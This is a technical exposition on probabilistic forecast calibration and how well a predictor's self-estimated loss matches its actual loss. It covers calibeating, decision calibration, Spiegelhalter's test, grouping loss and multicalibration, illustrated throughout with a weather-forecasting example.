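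The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld concluded in the same year that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster with feedback assigns probability 1 to achieving it. Over a short run, he argued, a score that rewards only calibration encourages hedging. Suppose a forecaster is sure that exactly one of the next two days will be wet, and 90% sure that it will be the first. The honest forecasts are 90% and 10%, and the expected squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of wet days among those given that forecast is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$. If the forecaster instead gives 50% for both days, the gap is certain to be zero, but the forecasts hide the belief that the first day is more likely to be wet.

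### A forecaster who never sees the outcomes

Dawid's result that a coherent forecaster is certain of being calibrated depends on feedback. Without feedback, a coherent forecaster can be certain that it is miscalibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a forecaster that doesn't learn the outcomes of exchangeable events expects to be calibrated on them only if it also considers them independent. Events are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to the forecaster's probabilities.

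A coin's probability of heads is fixed at either 0.9 or 0.5, each equally likely. Someone tosses it every day and hides the result from the forecaster, who gives heads a 70% chance each time and expects a squared loss of 0.21. The long-run average loss will be 0.13 if the probability is 0.9, and 0.29 if it is 0.5. The forecaster therefore knows that its average loss won't be 0.21 and that heads won't come up 70% of the time. But 70% is still the best forecast, because switching to 50% or 90% would raise the expected loss to 0.25.

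The tosses are independent given the coin's bias, but the forecaster doesn't know the bias, so a single head would raise its next forecast to about 76%. All the forecasts share the same uncertainty about the bias, so more tosses don't average it out. The self-estimate of 0.21 is the mean over two possible coins, and it is off by 0.08 whichever coin is in use. In the weather example, both winds occur, so the two losses average out to 0.21.

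If the forecaster could see the results, nine heads in ten tosses would raise the forecast to 89%, and further tosses would bring it closer to the true bias. Dawid's certainty is also justified here, because the true bias is one of the two the forecaster considered.

### Is miscalibration the normal case?

Belot argues in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) that a Bayesian's certainty of being calibrated is irrational because calibration is rare. He uses a weak test, high-low calibration, which requires the average error to tend to zero both on days with a forecast of at least 50% and on days with a lower forecast. Mark Schervish had shown in 1985 that every forecaster fails this test on uncountably many sequences of weather, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable forecasting rule fails. Dawid replied that the sequences on which all computable rules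 fail must still be sparse, since any computable Bayesian forecaster gives them a total probability of zero.

Belot instead uses topology to measure the size of a set, without any forecaster's probabilities. A set of weather sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is *meagre* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Topologists call a property *typical* if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

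His proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding a finite stretch of days to a weather record. A set is meagre if the second player can always keep the resulting infinite sequence out of it. To make a forecaster miscalibrated, she adds a wet day whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise, so each day's error is at least 0.5 in size. She continues until the average error is at least 0.25 on the low-forecast days or below −0.25 on the high-forecast days. A long enough stretch always achieves this, however good the earlier forecasts were. She does this on every turn, so at least one of the two averages never settles at zero. For every forecaster, the set of sequences on which it is calibrated is therefore meagre. Since there are only countably many computable forecasting rules, all of them are miscalibrated on a typical sequence.

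Jessi Cisewski and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object that Belot's topological standard requires extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. Suppose the second player in the game adds wet days until 99% of all days so far are wet, then on her next turn adds dry days until 99% are dry, and keeps alternating. The frequency of rain never settles, so a settled frequency is also rare in the topological sense. Yet the frequency of heads for a fair coin settles with probability one. Someone who expected whatever is "typical" would have to be certain that the frequency will never settle, which is at least as dogmatic as being certain of one's calibration. This seems a good reason not to read "typical" as "likely". Belot's argument still shows that after any finite record, however good, the forecaster may go on to fail.

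The philosopher Adam Elga proposed another reply in 2016, to Belot's related argument about Bayesians' certainty that their opinions will converge to the truth. He suggested dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a union of infinitely many exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Bayesians who keep the rule only for finite unions may doubt that they will reach the truth. However, *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) shows that the probabilities Elga proposed can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

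Giving up countable additivity, as Elga proposes, also makes little difference for calibration. It lets a forecaster doubt that it will be calibrated in the infinite limit, since Dawid's proof needs countable additivity there. But over a fixed number of days $n$, with finitely many possible observations each day, finite additivity already implies that the average error has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a quantity is to be far from its mean, the forecaster must be at least 99% sure that its average forecast will be within 5 percentage points of the actual frequency of rain over the next 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

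### Beating a forecaster with the forecaster's own record

Outcomes can reveal what reflection can't, and using them takes no knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, group the days by forecast and split the average squared loss $B$ into two parts:

$$B = R + K.$$

The refinement score $R$ is the average variance of the outcomes within each group. The calibration score $K$ is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. Suppose it rains on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%. On those days, $K$ is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, $R$ is 0.24 and the average loss is 0.33, but the forecaster expects a loss of only 0.21. A forecaster who said 40% on those days would expect an average loss of 0.24 and would have that loss.

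That correction uses hindsight, but an observer can do almost as well from day to day. Whenever the forecaster says 70%, the observer states the fraction of earlier 70% days that were wet. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" and prove that in the long run it beats the forecaster's average squared loss by at least the forecaster's calibration score. The guarantee holds for any weather and any forecasts, even if an adversary chooses both.

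The forecaster can apply the same correction and announce the corrected number. This is incoherent by Dawid's standard, but it comes with the kind of guarantee he thought was missing, at least for squared loss. The corrected forecasts may be miscalibrated too, so a second observer might beat the first. Foster and Hart also give a procedure that is itself calibrated, but it has to choose its forecasts partly at random because of constructions like the one Oakes used. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomising forecaster can guarantee calibration while knowing nothing about the weather, which supports Seidenfeld's view that calibration does not prove expertise. Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by their Brier score.

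In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2025, revised June 2026) ask whether these guarantees still hold when the loss changes. The calibration guarantee holds for every bounded proper loss, because a small calibration score under squared loss implies a small one under the others. But calibeating a forecaster under squared loss does not guarantee calibeating it under another bounded proper loss. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts, one of which calibeats the other under squared loss but not under the spherical score. A calibrated forecaster's average loss is the average height of the loss's entropy curve at the stated forecasts, so losses with differently shaped curves can rank two forecasters differently.

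Stating the past frequency still works for every proper loss that changes smoothly enough with the forecast. The umbrella loss is not smooth enough, because it jumps at the forecast where the best action changes. For bounded losses in general, Foster and Hart use a randomised procedure that groups days by the combination of the forecaster's number and the observer's number. Log loss needs separate treatment because it is unbounded.

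The forecaster who says 70% on all 200 days is already calibrated, so an observer who states the past frequency does no better unless they also sort the days by wind.

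## Estimates that are right on average and wrong on single inputs

If a predictor is calibrated, its self-estimate equals its average loss at every value it outputs, for every proper loss. The proof takes one step from the identity $\ell(y,p)-H(p)=(y-p)\,H'(p)$. Average both sides over all the inputs that receive the same forecast $v$. The slope $H'(v)$ is the same for all of them, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y,v) \mid p(x)=v] - H(v) = \big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x)=v]-v\big)\,H'(v).$$

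Calibration means that the label occurs a fraction $v$ of the time among these inputs, which makes the right side zero. If someone acts on a calibrated forecast as if it were the true probability, their average loss will equal the loss they expected. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "no surprises".

The formula also shows how far the average loss differs from the self-estimate when the predictor is miscalibrated. If it rains on only 60% of the days with a 70% forecast, the average squared loss on those days is $0.21 + (-0.1)\times(-0.4) = 0.25$, compared with a self-estimate of 0.21. Gopalan and Hu prove that the ECE equals the largest change in the probability of any event defined by the forecast and the label when the real labels are replaced with labels drawn from the forecasts. For any loss between 0 and 1, the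 average loss and the average self-estimate across a whole population therefore differ by at most the ECE. Log loss has no such limit, because its slope is unbounded near 0 and 1.

With several labels, the same proof requires joint calibration because the slope is a vector and every component of the forecast matters, but for zero-one loss, top-label calibration is enough.

### Conditions for the overall average

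Someone who budgets for a year of mistakes doesn't need an estimate that is right at every forecast value. The overall average is right whenever

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,H'(p)] = 0,$$

and errors at different values can cancel in this equation. Suppose a forecaster says 70% on half the days and 30% on the other half, and it rains on 60% and 20% of them. The forecasts are 10 percentage points too high every day. But the average squared loss is 0.25 on the 70% days and 0.17 on the 30% days, which averages to 0.21, exactly the self-estimate. The same cancellation happens under log loss. It doesn't happen for someone who uses the forecasts to decide about an umbrella. That person carries one every day, expects to lose 0.05 a day on average, and actually loses 0.06.

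A weaker condition than calibration therefore has to specify the losses it covers. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines *decision calibration* for a chosen collection of losses. Each loss has a decision rule, which picks the best action for a forecast under that loss. For every pairing of a loss and a rule from the collection, the average loss with labels drawn from the forecasts must equal the average loss with the real labels. A user whose loss is in the collection can then compute their average loss before any outcome is known. They also have no reason to use another user's rule. Their own has the lowest average loss when labels are drawn from the forecasts, so it also has the lowest with the real labels. The forecaster can publish the collection so that users can check whether their loss is in it.

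*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that joint calibration implies decision calibration, and that approximate joint calibration implies approximate decision calibration if the losses are bounded. Decision calibration does not imply joint calibration, as the example of the forecaster with 70% and 30% days shows. Decision calibration, the weaker condition, is useful when there are many labels, because few inputs then share the same vector of probabilities, which makes joint calibration hard to check.

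With two labels, one condition, called *proper calibration*, covers all proper losses whose slopes lie between −1 and 1. For every interval of forecasts, the sum of the errors $y-p$ on inputs whose forecasts fall in it, divided by the total number of inputs, must be close to zero. Since $H$ is concave, its slope never increases with $p$. A slope that never increases and stays between −1 and 1 is an average of step functions, each equal to 1 below some threshold and −1 above it. If the normalized sum is within $\varepsilon$ of zero for every interval, each step function contributes at most $2\varepsilon$, so the average self-estimate is within $2\varepsilon$ of the average loss for all these losses.

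If the permitted error is exactly zero, proper calibration is no weaker than calibration, since an interval may contain a single value. It is weaker when small errors are allowed, because neighbouring errors of opposite sign cancel within an interval, whereas the ECE adds up the sizes of the errors at all values. Gopalan and colleagues note that an auditor can estimate the interval errors from a moderate sample, but no finite sample is large enough to estimate the ECE in general.

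A small smooth calibration error does not give this guarantee for every loss. The earlier predictor, which outputs 0.499 for inputs labelled 0 and 0.501 for inputs labelled 1, has a tiny smooth calibration error, and its squared-loss estimate of 0.250 is close to the actual 0.249. Under zero-one loss, however, its estimated error rate is 49.9%, while its actual error rate is 0%.

### Why training often gets the average right

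Most networks learn by minimising log loss or squared loss, without an explicit calibration requirement. Their outputs usually end up far from the true probabilities, yet many networks are well calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues explain this by asking how much a simple adjustment of the outputs could still lower the loss.

An adjustment replaces each forecast $v$ by $v+\eta(v)$. It counts as simple if $\eta$ never changes by more than $v$ does, so that similar forecasts get similar corrections. Let $G$ be the largest reduction in average squared loss that any simple adjustment can achieve. Let $S$ be the smooth calibration error, which is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,\eta(p)]$ over functions $\eta$ of the same kind with values between −1 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

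$$S^2 \le G \le 2S.$$

Both bounds come from the reduction in loss that an adjustment brings:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-p-\eta(p))^2] = 2\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,\eta(p)]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(p)^2].$$

The first term on the right is at most $2S$ and the second can only lower the total, so $G \le 2S$. For the lower bound, let $\eta$ be a function that attains $S$. Adjusting the forecasts by $S\eta$ instead of $\eta$ reduces the loss by $2S^2 - S^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(p)^2]$, which is at least $S^2$. (If the adjustment pushes a forecast below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest limit lowers the loss further.) For a forecaster who always says 70% where it rains 60% of the time, $S$ is 0.1. The best adjustment lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.24, so $G$ is 0.01, which equals $S^2$.

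This result also limits the error of the average self-estimate. Under squared loss, that error is $\mathbb{E}[(y-p)(1-2p)]$. Since $1-2p$ changes twice as fast as $p$, the error is at most $2S$, and so at most $2\sqrt{G}$. If no simple adjustment could lower the squared loss by more than 0.0001, the average self-estimate is within 0.02 of the average loss.

For log loss, Błasiok and colleagues prove a similar pair of bounds for adjustments to the logit, $t=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the number a network computes just before turning it into a probability. The self-estimate is exactly right on average under an even weaker condition than these bounds require, namely that no rescaling of the logits would lower the average log loss. Multiplying every logit by a common factor $a$ changes the log loss to $\ln(1+e^{at})-yat$, and the derivative of its average at $a=1$ is $\mathbb{E}[(p-y)\,t]$. Since $H'(p)=-t$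 for log loss, this derivative equals the average loss minus the average self-estimate. Under the condition, the derivative is zero, so the two averages are equal.

A deep network can represent a simple adjustment with a few extra layers. If an adjustment would lower the loss noticeably, further training or a slightly larger network should find it, so a well-trained network should have little left to gain. Błasiok and colleagues present this argument as intuition and call one version of it speculative. They prove the conclusion for an idealised procedure that minimises squared loss plus $\lambda$ times the complexity of the predictor. If the procedure can choose any simple adjustment of a predictor, and each adjustment adds at most one unit of complexity, then $G$ is at most $\lambda$.

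### When training leaves a gap

One cause of failure is a model family that cannot represent the adjustment. Logistic regression, for example, makes the logit a linear function of the input. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, one spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. The fitted curve rises smoothly and reaches about 80% just below 1, where the true probability is still 50%. A constant forecast of 50% is also a logistic regression and is perfectly calibrated, but fitting does not select it because its log loss is higher.

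A logistic regression's average self-estimate matches its average log loss on the population it was fitted to, even when its estimates at particular forecast values are wrong. This is because fitting can rescale the logits, so the best fit already has the scale that minimizes average log loss, and at that scale the two averages are equal.

Another cause is a difference between the loss on the training examples and the loss on new ones. Older image classifiers were trained until they fit small data sets almost perfectly. Many adjustments could still lower their loss on new images, though none could lower their training loss much. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that newer models are better calibrated because they train on so much data that the two losses nearly coincide. For a language model, this argument applies to the probabilities of the next piece of text, not to the chance that a whole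 answer is correct.

The usual fix is to fit an adjustment on held-out data. Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing adjustment by pooling neighbouring forecasts and replacing them with the observed frequency of the label in the pool. On the data used for the fit, the new self-estimate then equals the average loss at every forecast value. Gopalan and colleagues show that the adjusted forecasts do nearly as well as the best non-decreasing adjustment on every bounded proper loss at once. They also show that no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate the largest reduction that a simple adjustment could make in any proper loss.

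### Spiegelhalter's test

Even a perfect forecaster's average loss will differ somewhat from the self-estimate on a finite record. In 1986 the statistician David Spiegelhalter worked out how large a difference chance can explain. Stata's *brier*, the manual page for a command that runs his test, gives the formulas. Let $B$ be the average squared loss over $N$ forecasts. If every forecast equals the true probability, then

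$$\mathbb{E}[B]=\frac1N\sum_i p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[B]=\frac1{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)(1-2p_i)^2.$$

The expected value is the average self-estimate. Dividing the gap by its standard deviation gives

$$Z=\frac{B-\mathbb{E}[B]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[B]}}=\frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)(1-2p_i)^2}}.$$

The numerator is the residual identity for squared loss, summed over the record. The denominator follows because a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p_i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$ and the variances of independent outcomes add. With many forecasts, $Z$ has approximately a standard normal distribution, so values beyond about ±2 are suspicious. *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test*, part of the documentation for calzone, a software package for measuring calibration, checks this normal approximation by simulation. At the 5% level, the test rejected calibration in 4.9% of 10,000 simulated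 data sets, each containing 1,000 calibrated forecasts.

A positive $Z$ means that the loss was higher than the forecasts implied, and a negative $Z$ that it was lower. For the forecaster who says 70% on all 200 days, with outcomes that match the true rates, the calculation gives:

| Days | Wet days | Numerator | Denominator | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 140 | 0 | 2.59 | 0 |
| 100 with a west wind | 90 | −8 | 1.83 | −4.36 |
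| 100 with an east wind | 50 | +8 | 1.83 | +4.36 |

If the true chance were 70% on every day, a value as extreme as 4.36 in either direction would occur less than once in 50,000 tries. The forecaster passes the test on the whole record but clearly fails it on each half. *Predicating Predictivity*, a blog post that extends the test to several outcomes and other losses, also notes that high values on subsets may reveal biases. It mainly proposes using the test in reverse, to check the player rather than the model. If a model of human chess players is trustworthy, an extreme $Z$ is reason to suspect that the player is getting moves from a computer.

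The comparison with the self-estimate makes Spiegelhalter's test fairer than a raw Brier score. A forecaster in a desert city will have a low score almost regardless of skill, because it hardly ever rains. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* points out that two perfect models can have different Brier scores if the true risks differ, and that a low score does not show good calibration. Spiegelhalter's test allows for the difficulty of the cases, but it estimates that difficulty from the forecaster's own probabilities.

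*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* applies the test to four methods that gave the probability that each of 73 psychology experiments would produce a significant result when repeated. The methods were much less accurate than their own probabilities implied, with $Z$ ranging from 5.2 to 10.0. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.289 to 0.394, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. On 18 economics experiments, one of the same methods had a $Z$ of 0.8, but with so few cases the test could easily miss a moderate error.

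$Z$ can also be small when the errors are large. Forecasts of 50% don't affect it, because their squared loss is the same for either outcome. Errors on the two sides of 50% can also cancel. If a forecaster says 70% and 30% equally often, and the true frequencies are 60% and 20%, the expected numerator is zero no matter how long the record is. The calzone documentation warns that the test has little power to detect a shift in how common the label is.

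Stata's manual has a similar example, in which a pundit forecast 20 basketball games and gave an average chance of 48% to a team that won 65% of them. The Brier score was 0.183, the self-estimate works out at 0.206, and $Z$ was only −0.63. Stata's p-value is also the probability of a higher $Z$, not one further from zero, so it can detect only losses that are larger than expected. The forecaster in the weather example would get a p-value close to 1 on west-wind days.

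*The Safety INdEx of Prehospital On Scene Triage (SINEPOST) study* used the test to tune a model that helps ambulance crews decide whether to take a patient to hospital. The researchers adjusted the weight of the positive cases until $Z$ went from −3.668 to 0.111. They reported that the outcome still occurred 1.042 times as often as the tuned model predicted (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.07), so the model passed the test even though it slightly underestimated the risk on average. A small $Z$ is also weak evidence of calibration when the model was tuned to make $Z$ small.

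The test also assumes that outcomes are independent. Wet days tend to come in runs, which makes the average loss vary more than the formula implies, so a large $Z$ is less conclusive with real weather.

### Spread and error in ensemble forecasts

Weather forecasters make a similar check for quantities such as temperature. An ensemble forecast runs a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The average of the runs is the forecast, and the variance among them is the self-estimate of its squared error. The standard deviation of the runs is called the spread.

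If the real temperature behaves like one more run of the model, the expected squared error of the average is the variance among the runs times $1+1/M$, where $M$ is the number of runs. The extra $1/M$ accounts for sampling error in the average. With 50 runs and a variance of 4 square degrees, the expected squared error is 4.08 square degrees. Forecasters group days by variance and compare each group's mean squared error with this prediction. If the errors are consistently larger, the ensemble is overconfident.

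Like calibration, this check applies to groups of forecasts. If two weather patterns produce the same spread, the forecasts can pass as a group even though errors are larger than the spread implies under one pattern and smaller under the other.

### Splitting the loss in three

To measure the errors that calibration checks miss, Meelis Kull and Peter Flach divided the expected loss into three parts. Let $c(x)$ be the frequency of the label among all inputs that receive the same forecast as $x$, which is what perfect recalibration would output. For squared loss,

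$$\mathbb{E}[(y-p)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-p^*)^2]}_{\text{grouping}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[p^*(1-p^*)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives a short proof. The expected loss is the irreducible part plus $\mathbb{E}[(p-p^*)^2]$, and $p-p^*$ is the sum of $p-c$ and $c-p^*$. Among inputs with the same forecast, $p-c$ is constant and $c-p^*$ averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. The expected loss is therefore the irreducible part plus $\mathbb{E}[(p-c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(c-p^*)^2]$.

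The grouping loss is therefore the variance of the true probability among inputs that share a forecast. In the weather example, the calibration loss is 0 because 70% of the days are wet, matching the forecast. The true chance differs from 70% by 20 percentage points every day, so the grouping loss is $0.2^2=0.04$. The irreducible loss is the average of $0.9\times0.1$ and $0.5\times0.5$, which is 0.17. The three add up to 0.21, the self-estimate. For any calibrated predictor, the average self-estimate is the sum of the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. This total is correct, but it doesn't show how much of the loss a better predictor could remove.

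The split between grouping loss and irreducible loss depends on what counts as the input. If the records did not include the wind, every day would have the same true probability of 70% given the available information, so the grouping loss would be 0 and the irreducible loss 0.21. Tasche suggests calling the grouping loss "information gap loss", since it comes from information that the input contains and the forecast does not use.

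Recalibration cannot recover that information, because it uses only the forecast. Tasche credits Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler with observing in 1977 that forecasts can pass every calibration check and still be far from the true probabilities. Recalibration is enough only if the forecasts already rank the inputs in the same order as their true probabilities, with no ties between inputs whose true probabilities differ. Otherwise, Kull and Flach advise training a new model.

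### Measuring the grouping loss

Grouping loss depends on $p^*$, so nobody can calculate it directly from ordinary data, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues showed how to calculate a lower bound. They divide the inputs that have the same forecast into regions and compare the label's frequency in each region with its frequency in the whole group. By the law of total variance, the grouping loss is the variance of the label's frequency between regions plus the average variance of $p^*$ within regions. The second term is unknown but can't be negative, so the first is a lower bound.

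How tight the bound is depends on how the regions are chosen. Dividing the 200 days by wind captures the whole grouping loss of 0.04. If each day of the week has the same mix of winds, dividing the days by weekday captures none of it.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a decision tree to find regions with different label frequencies. A tree can find differences that are only noise, so they build it on one part of the data and measure the frequencies on another. Two biases remain, and both make the estimate too high:

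- Frequencies vary by chance. If every day had a 70% chance of rain and each region held ten days, the frequencies would still have a variance of about 0.02. The method subtracts an estimate of this noise.
- Real forecasts rarely repeat exactly, so the method has to sort them into bins. A bin that contains forecasts of 61% and 69% will show differences in frequency that the forecasts already account for. The method estimates these differences from a smooth calibration curve and subtracts them too.

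In simulations with known probabilities, the corrected bound was close to the true grouping loss when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high. Perez-Lebel and colleagues recommend about 15 bins and about a dozen examples per region.

They then tested 15 image classifiers, all from 2022 or earlier, that had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same kinds of object, most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, a network called ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated but still strongly overconfident on some images and underconfident on others, and its grouping loss was larger than its calibration loss. The two groups of images appeared to differ in how realistic they were and in the type of rendition. ViT L-16,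 which has a different design and slightly higher accuracy, had a lower estimated grouping loss, so accuracy alone does not determine grouping loss.

Digitally corrupted photographs gave similar results, but on ordinary ImageNet photographs the method found little or no grouping loss. A test on text showed the same contrast. Perez-Lebel and colleagues trained BART, a 2019 language model, to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, using five of the ten topics in a Yahoo Answers collection. They found grouping loss on the five unseen topics, both before and after recalibration, but no evidence of it on the five training topics.

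The method gives only a lower bound, so a model with a low value may still have grouping loss. The tree may have missed the split that matters, as splitting by weekday would in the weather example. A high value is more informative because it shows that the model's confidence is systematically wrong in regions that someone can identify from the input.

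## Beating the self-estimate means finding a miscalibrated group

The forecaster who says 70% every day has a self-estimate of 0.21 under squared loss, but the true expected loss is 0.13 on west-wind days and 0.29 on east-wind days. A second model trained on records of the wind and past losses could give both correct figures. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a loss predictor can beat the self-estimate only if the forecasts are miscalibrated on some group of inputs, such as the west-wind days here, and that the differences between the two estimates identify the group. Conversely, someone who knows of a miscalibrated group can build a loss predictor that beats the self-estimate, unless the group's forecasts are at a blind spot of the loss.

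### The advantage of a loss predictor

A loss predictor $f$ receives some information about an input and outputs a number. As in any regression, its error is the squared gap between that number and the loss that occurs. Its *advantage* is the mean squared error of the self-estimate minus its own:

$$\mathrm{adv}(f)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(y,p)-H(p))^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(y,p)-f)^2\big].$$

For a loss predictor that gives 0.13 with a west wind and 0.29 with an east wind, the mean squared errors are:

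| Estimate of the loss | West wind | East wind | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-estimate (0.21) | 0.0208 | 0.0464 | 0.0336 |
| Loss predictor (0.13 or 0.29) | 0.0144 | 0.0400 | 0.0272 |
| Advantage | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |

Most of the error in the first two rows is due to chance. This loss predictor already gives the true expected loss, so no loss predictor that uses only the wind can get an error below 0.0272.

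In general, a loss predictor that gives the true expected loss on every input has an advantage of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)^2\,H'(p)^2\big],$$

and no other can have more. In the example this is $0.2^2\times0.4^2=0.0064$. Gollakota and colleagues assume losses between 0 and 1, which keeps the slope $H'(p)$ between −1 and 1. (Log loss fits the theory only if forecasts stay away from 0 and 1.) The advantage therefore never exceeds $\mathbb{E}[(p^*-p)^2]$, which is how much the true probabilities would lower the forecaster's squared loss. A large advantage always means that the forecasts themselves have at least that much room for improvement.

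### Calibration within groups

Recalibrating each group separately fails when groups overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's risk score. If the score is too high for older patients and too low for patients from one clinic, an older patient from that clinic would need two different corrections.

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced a stronger requirement in *Multicalibration* (2018) to prevent this kind of unfairness. A predictor is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated within every group that a chosen class of computations can pick out, including overlapping groups.

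The theorem on loss prediction uses weights instead of groups. A weight function $c$ gives each input a number between −1 and 1, which may depend on the forecast and on anything else on record. (A group is the special case in which the weight is 1 inside the group and 0 outside.) The *multicalibration error* of $p$ for a class $\mathcal{C}$ of weight functions is

$$\mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p)=\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,c\big]\Big|.$$

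A weight function that makes this average large is a *witness* to a violation, and the size of the average is the magnitude of the violation. For the 200 days, a weight of 1 on west-wind days and −1 on east-wind days stops the forecast errors of 0.2 and −0.2 from cancelling, so the magnitude is 0.2.

If the weight can depend only on the forecast, it is the same on all 200 days, and the average is zero because the forecaster is calibrated. Gopalan and Hu show that the maximum equals the ECE when $\mathcal{C}$ contains every function of the forecast with values between −1 and 1.

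### The theorem and its proof

Take a class $\mathcal{F}$ of loss predictors with values between 0 and 1. Each $f$ in the class produces one weight function, which is its difference from the self-estimate times the slope of the entropy curve:

$$c=\big(f-H(p)\big)\,H'(p).$$

Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the collection of these weight functions. Gollakota and colleagues prove that

$$\tfrac12\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{adv}(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p)\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}'}\mathrm{adv}(f)}.$$

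The class $\mathcal{F}'$ on the right is slightly larger than $\mathcal{F}$ and contains every mixture $(1-\beta)H(p)+\beta f$ with $\beta$ between −1 and 1, cut off at 0 and 1. The theorem needs these mixtures because a loss predictor can pick out the right group but exaggerate how much its loss differs. One that gives 0.01 with a west wind and 0.41 with an east wind has an advantage of −0.008, so it does worse than the self-estimate although it ranks the winds correctly. Mixing it with the self-estimate at $\beta=0.4$ gives 0.13 and 0.29. Negative values of $\beta$ correct loss predictors that rank the winds in the wrong order.

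For the proof, write $r$ for the error of the self-estimate and $\delta$ for the difference between the two estimates:

$$r=\ell(y,p)-H(p)=(y-p)\,H'(p),\qquad \delta=f-H(p).$$

The error of the loss predictor is then $r-\delta$, and expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{adv}(f)=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mathbb{E}[(r-\delta)^2]=2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta r]-\mathbb{E}[\delta^2].$$

To get the left-hand inequality, drop the last term, which can only lower the advantage:

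$$\mathrm{adv}(f)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta r]=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\cdot\delta H'(p)\big].$$

The factor $\delta H'(p)$ is the weight function that $f$ contributes to $\mathcal{C}$. So if $f$ has advantage $\alpha$, its weight function is a witness of magnitude at least $\alpha/2$.

The right-hand inequality starts from a witness and builds a loss predictor. Let $m$ be the multicalibration error, and let $f$ be the loss predictor whose weight function attains it. Flip the sign of $\delta$ if necessary, so that $\mathbb{E}[\delta r]=m$. Now start from the self-estimate and add $m\delta$ instead of the whole of $\delta$. The advantage of the result is

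$$2m\,\mathbb{E}[\delta r]-m^2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]\;\ge\;2m^2-m^2=m^2,$$

because $\delta$ is never larger than 1 in size. If the new estimate falls below 0 or above 1, cutting it off there brings it closer to the loss. The new loss predictor is one of the mixtures in $\mathcal{F}'$, with $\beta$ equal to $m$ or $-m$. So the best advantage in $\mathcal{F}'$ is at least $m^2$, and taking the square root finishes the proof.

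Both steps are familiar from boosting and gradient descent, which improve a model through small corrections. Only the identity for $r$, which turns an error in the loss estimate into an error in the forecast, is specific to loss prediction.

In the example, $\delta$ is −0.08 with a west wind and 0.08 with an east wind, and the slope is −0.4. The weight function is therefore 0.032 and −0.032, and its average against forecast errors of 0.2 and −0.2 is 0.0064. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains only this loss predictor, the two inequalities become

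$$0.0032\;\le\;0.0064\;\le\;0.08.$$

The witness of 0.0064 is smaller than the forecast error because the theorem's weights multiply that error by the slope (0.4) and by the difference between the two loss estimates (0.08). With weights of 1 and −1, the same days gave a violation of 0.2, and $0.2\times0.4\times0.08=0.0064$.

The slope also explains the exceptions. It is zero at a blind spot, so miscalibration there adds nothing to the witness and doesn't help a loss predictor beat the self-estimate. Rabanser and Papernot restate the theorem for zero-one loss, whose slope is 1 below 50% and −1 above it, so miscalibration at a forecast of 52% counts as much as the same miscalibration at 90%.

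### Repairing the forecasts

Hebert-Johnson and colleagues found that a witness can also correct the forecasts. The algebra is the same, with the label in place of the loss. If a weight function $c$ has magnitude $m$ (and a positive average), adding $m\,c$ to each forecast lowers the mean squared loss by at least $m^2$. With weights of 1 and −1 for the two winds, $m$ is 0.2, so the forecasts become 90% and 50%. The mean squared loss falls by exactly $0.2^2$, from 0.21 to 0.17.

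These are the true probabilities, so the new self-estimates of 0.09 and 0.25 equal the true expected losses. A loss predictor whose only input is the wind can therefore no longer beat them.

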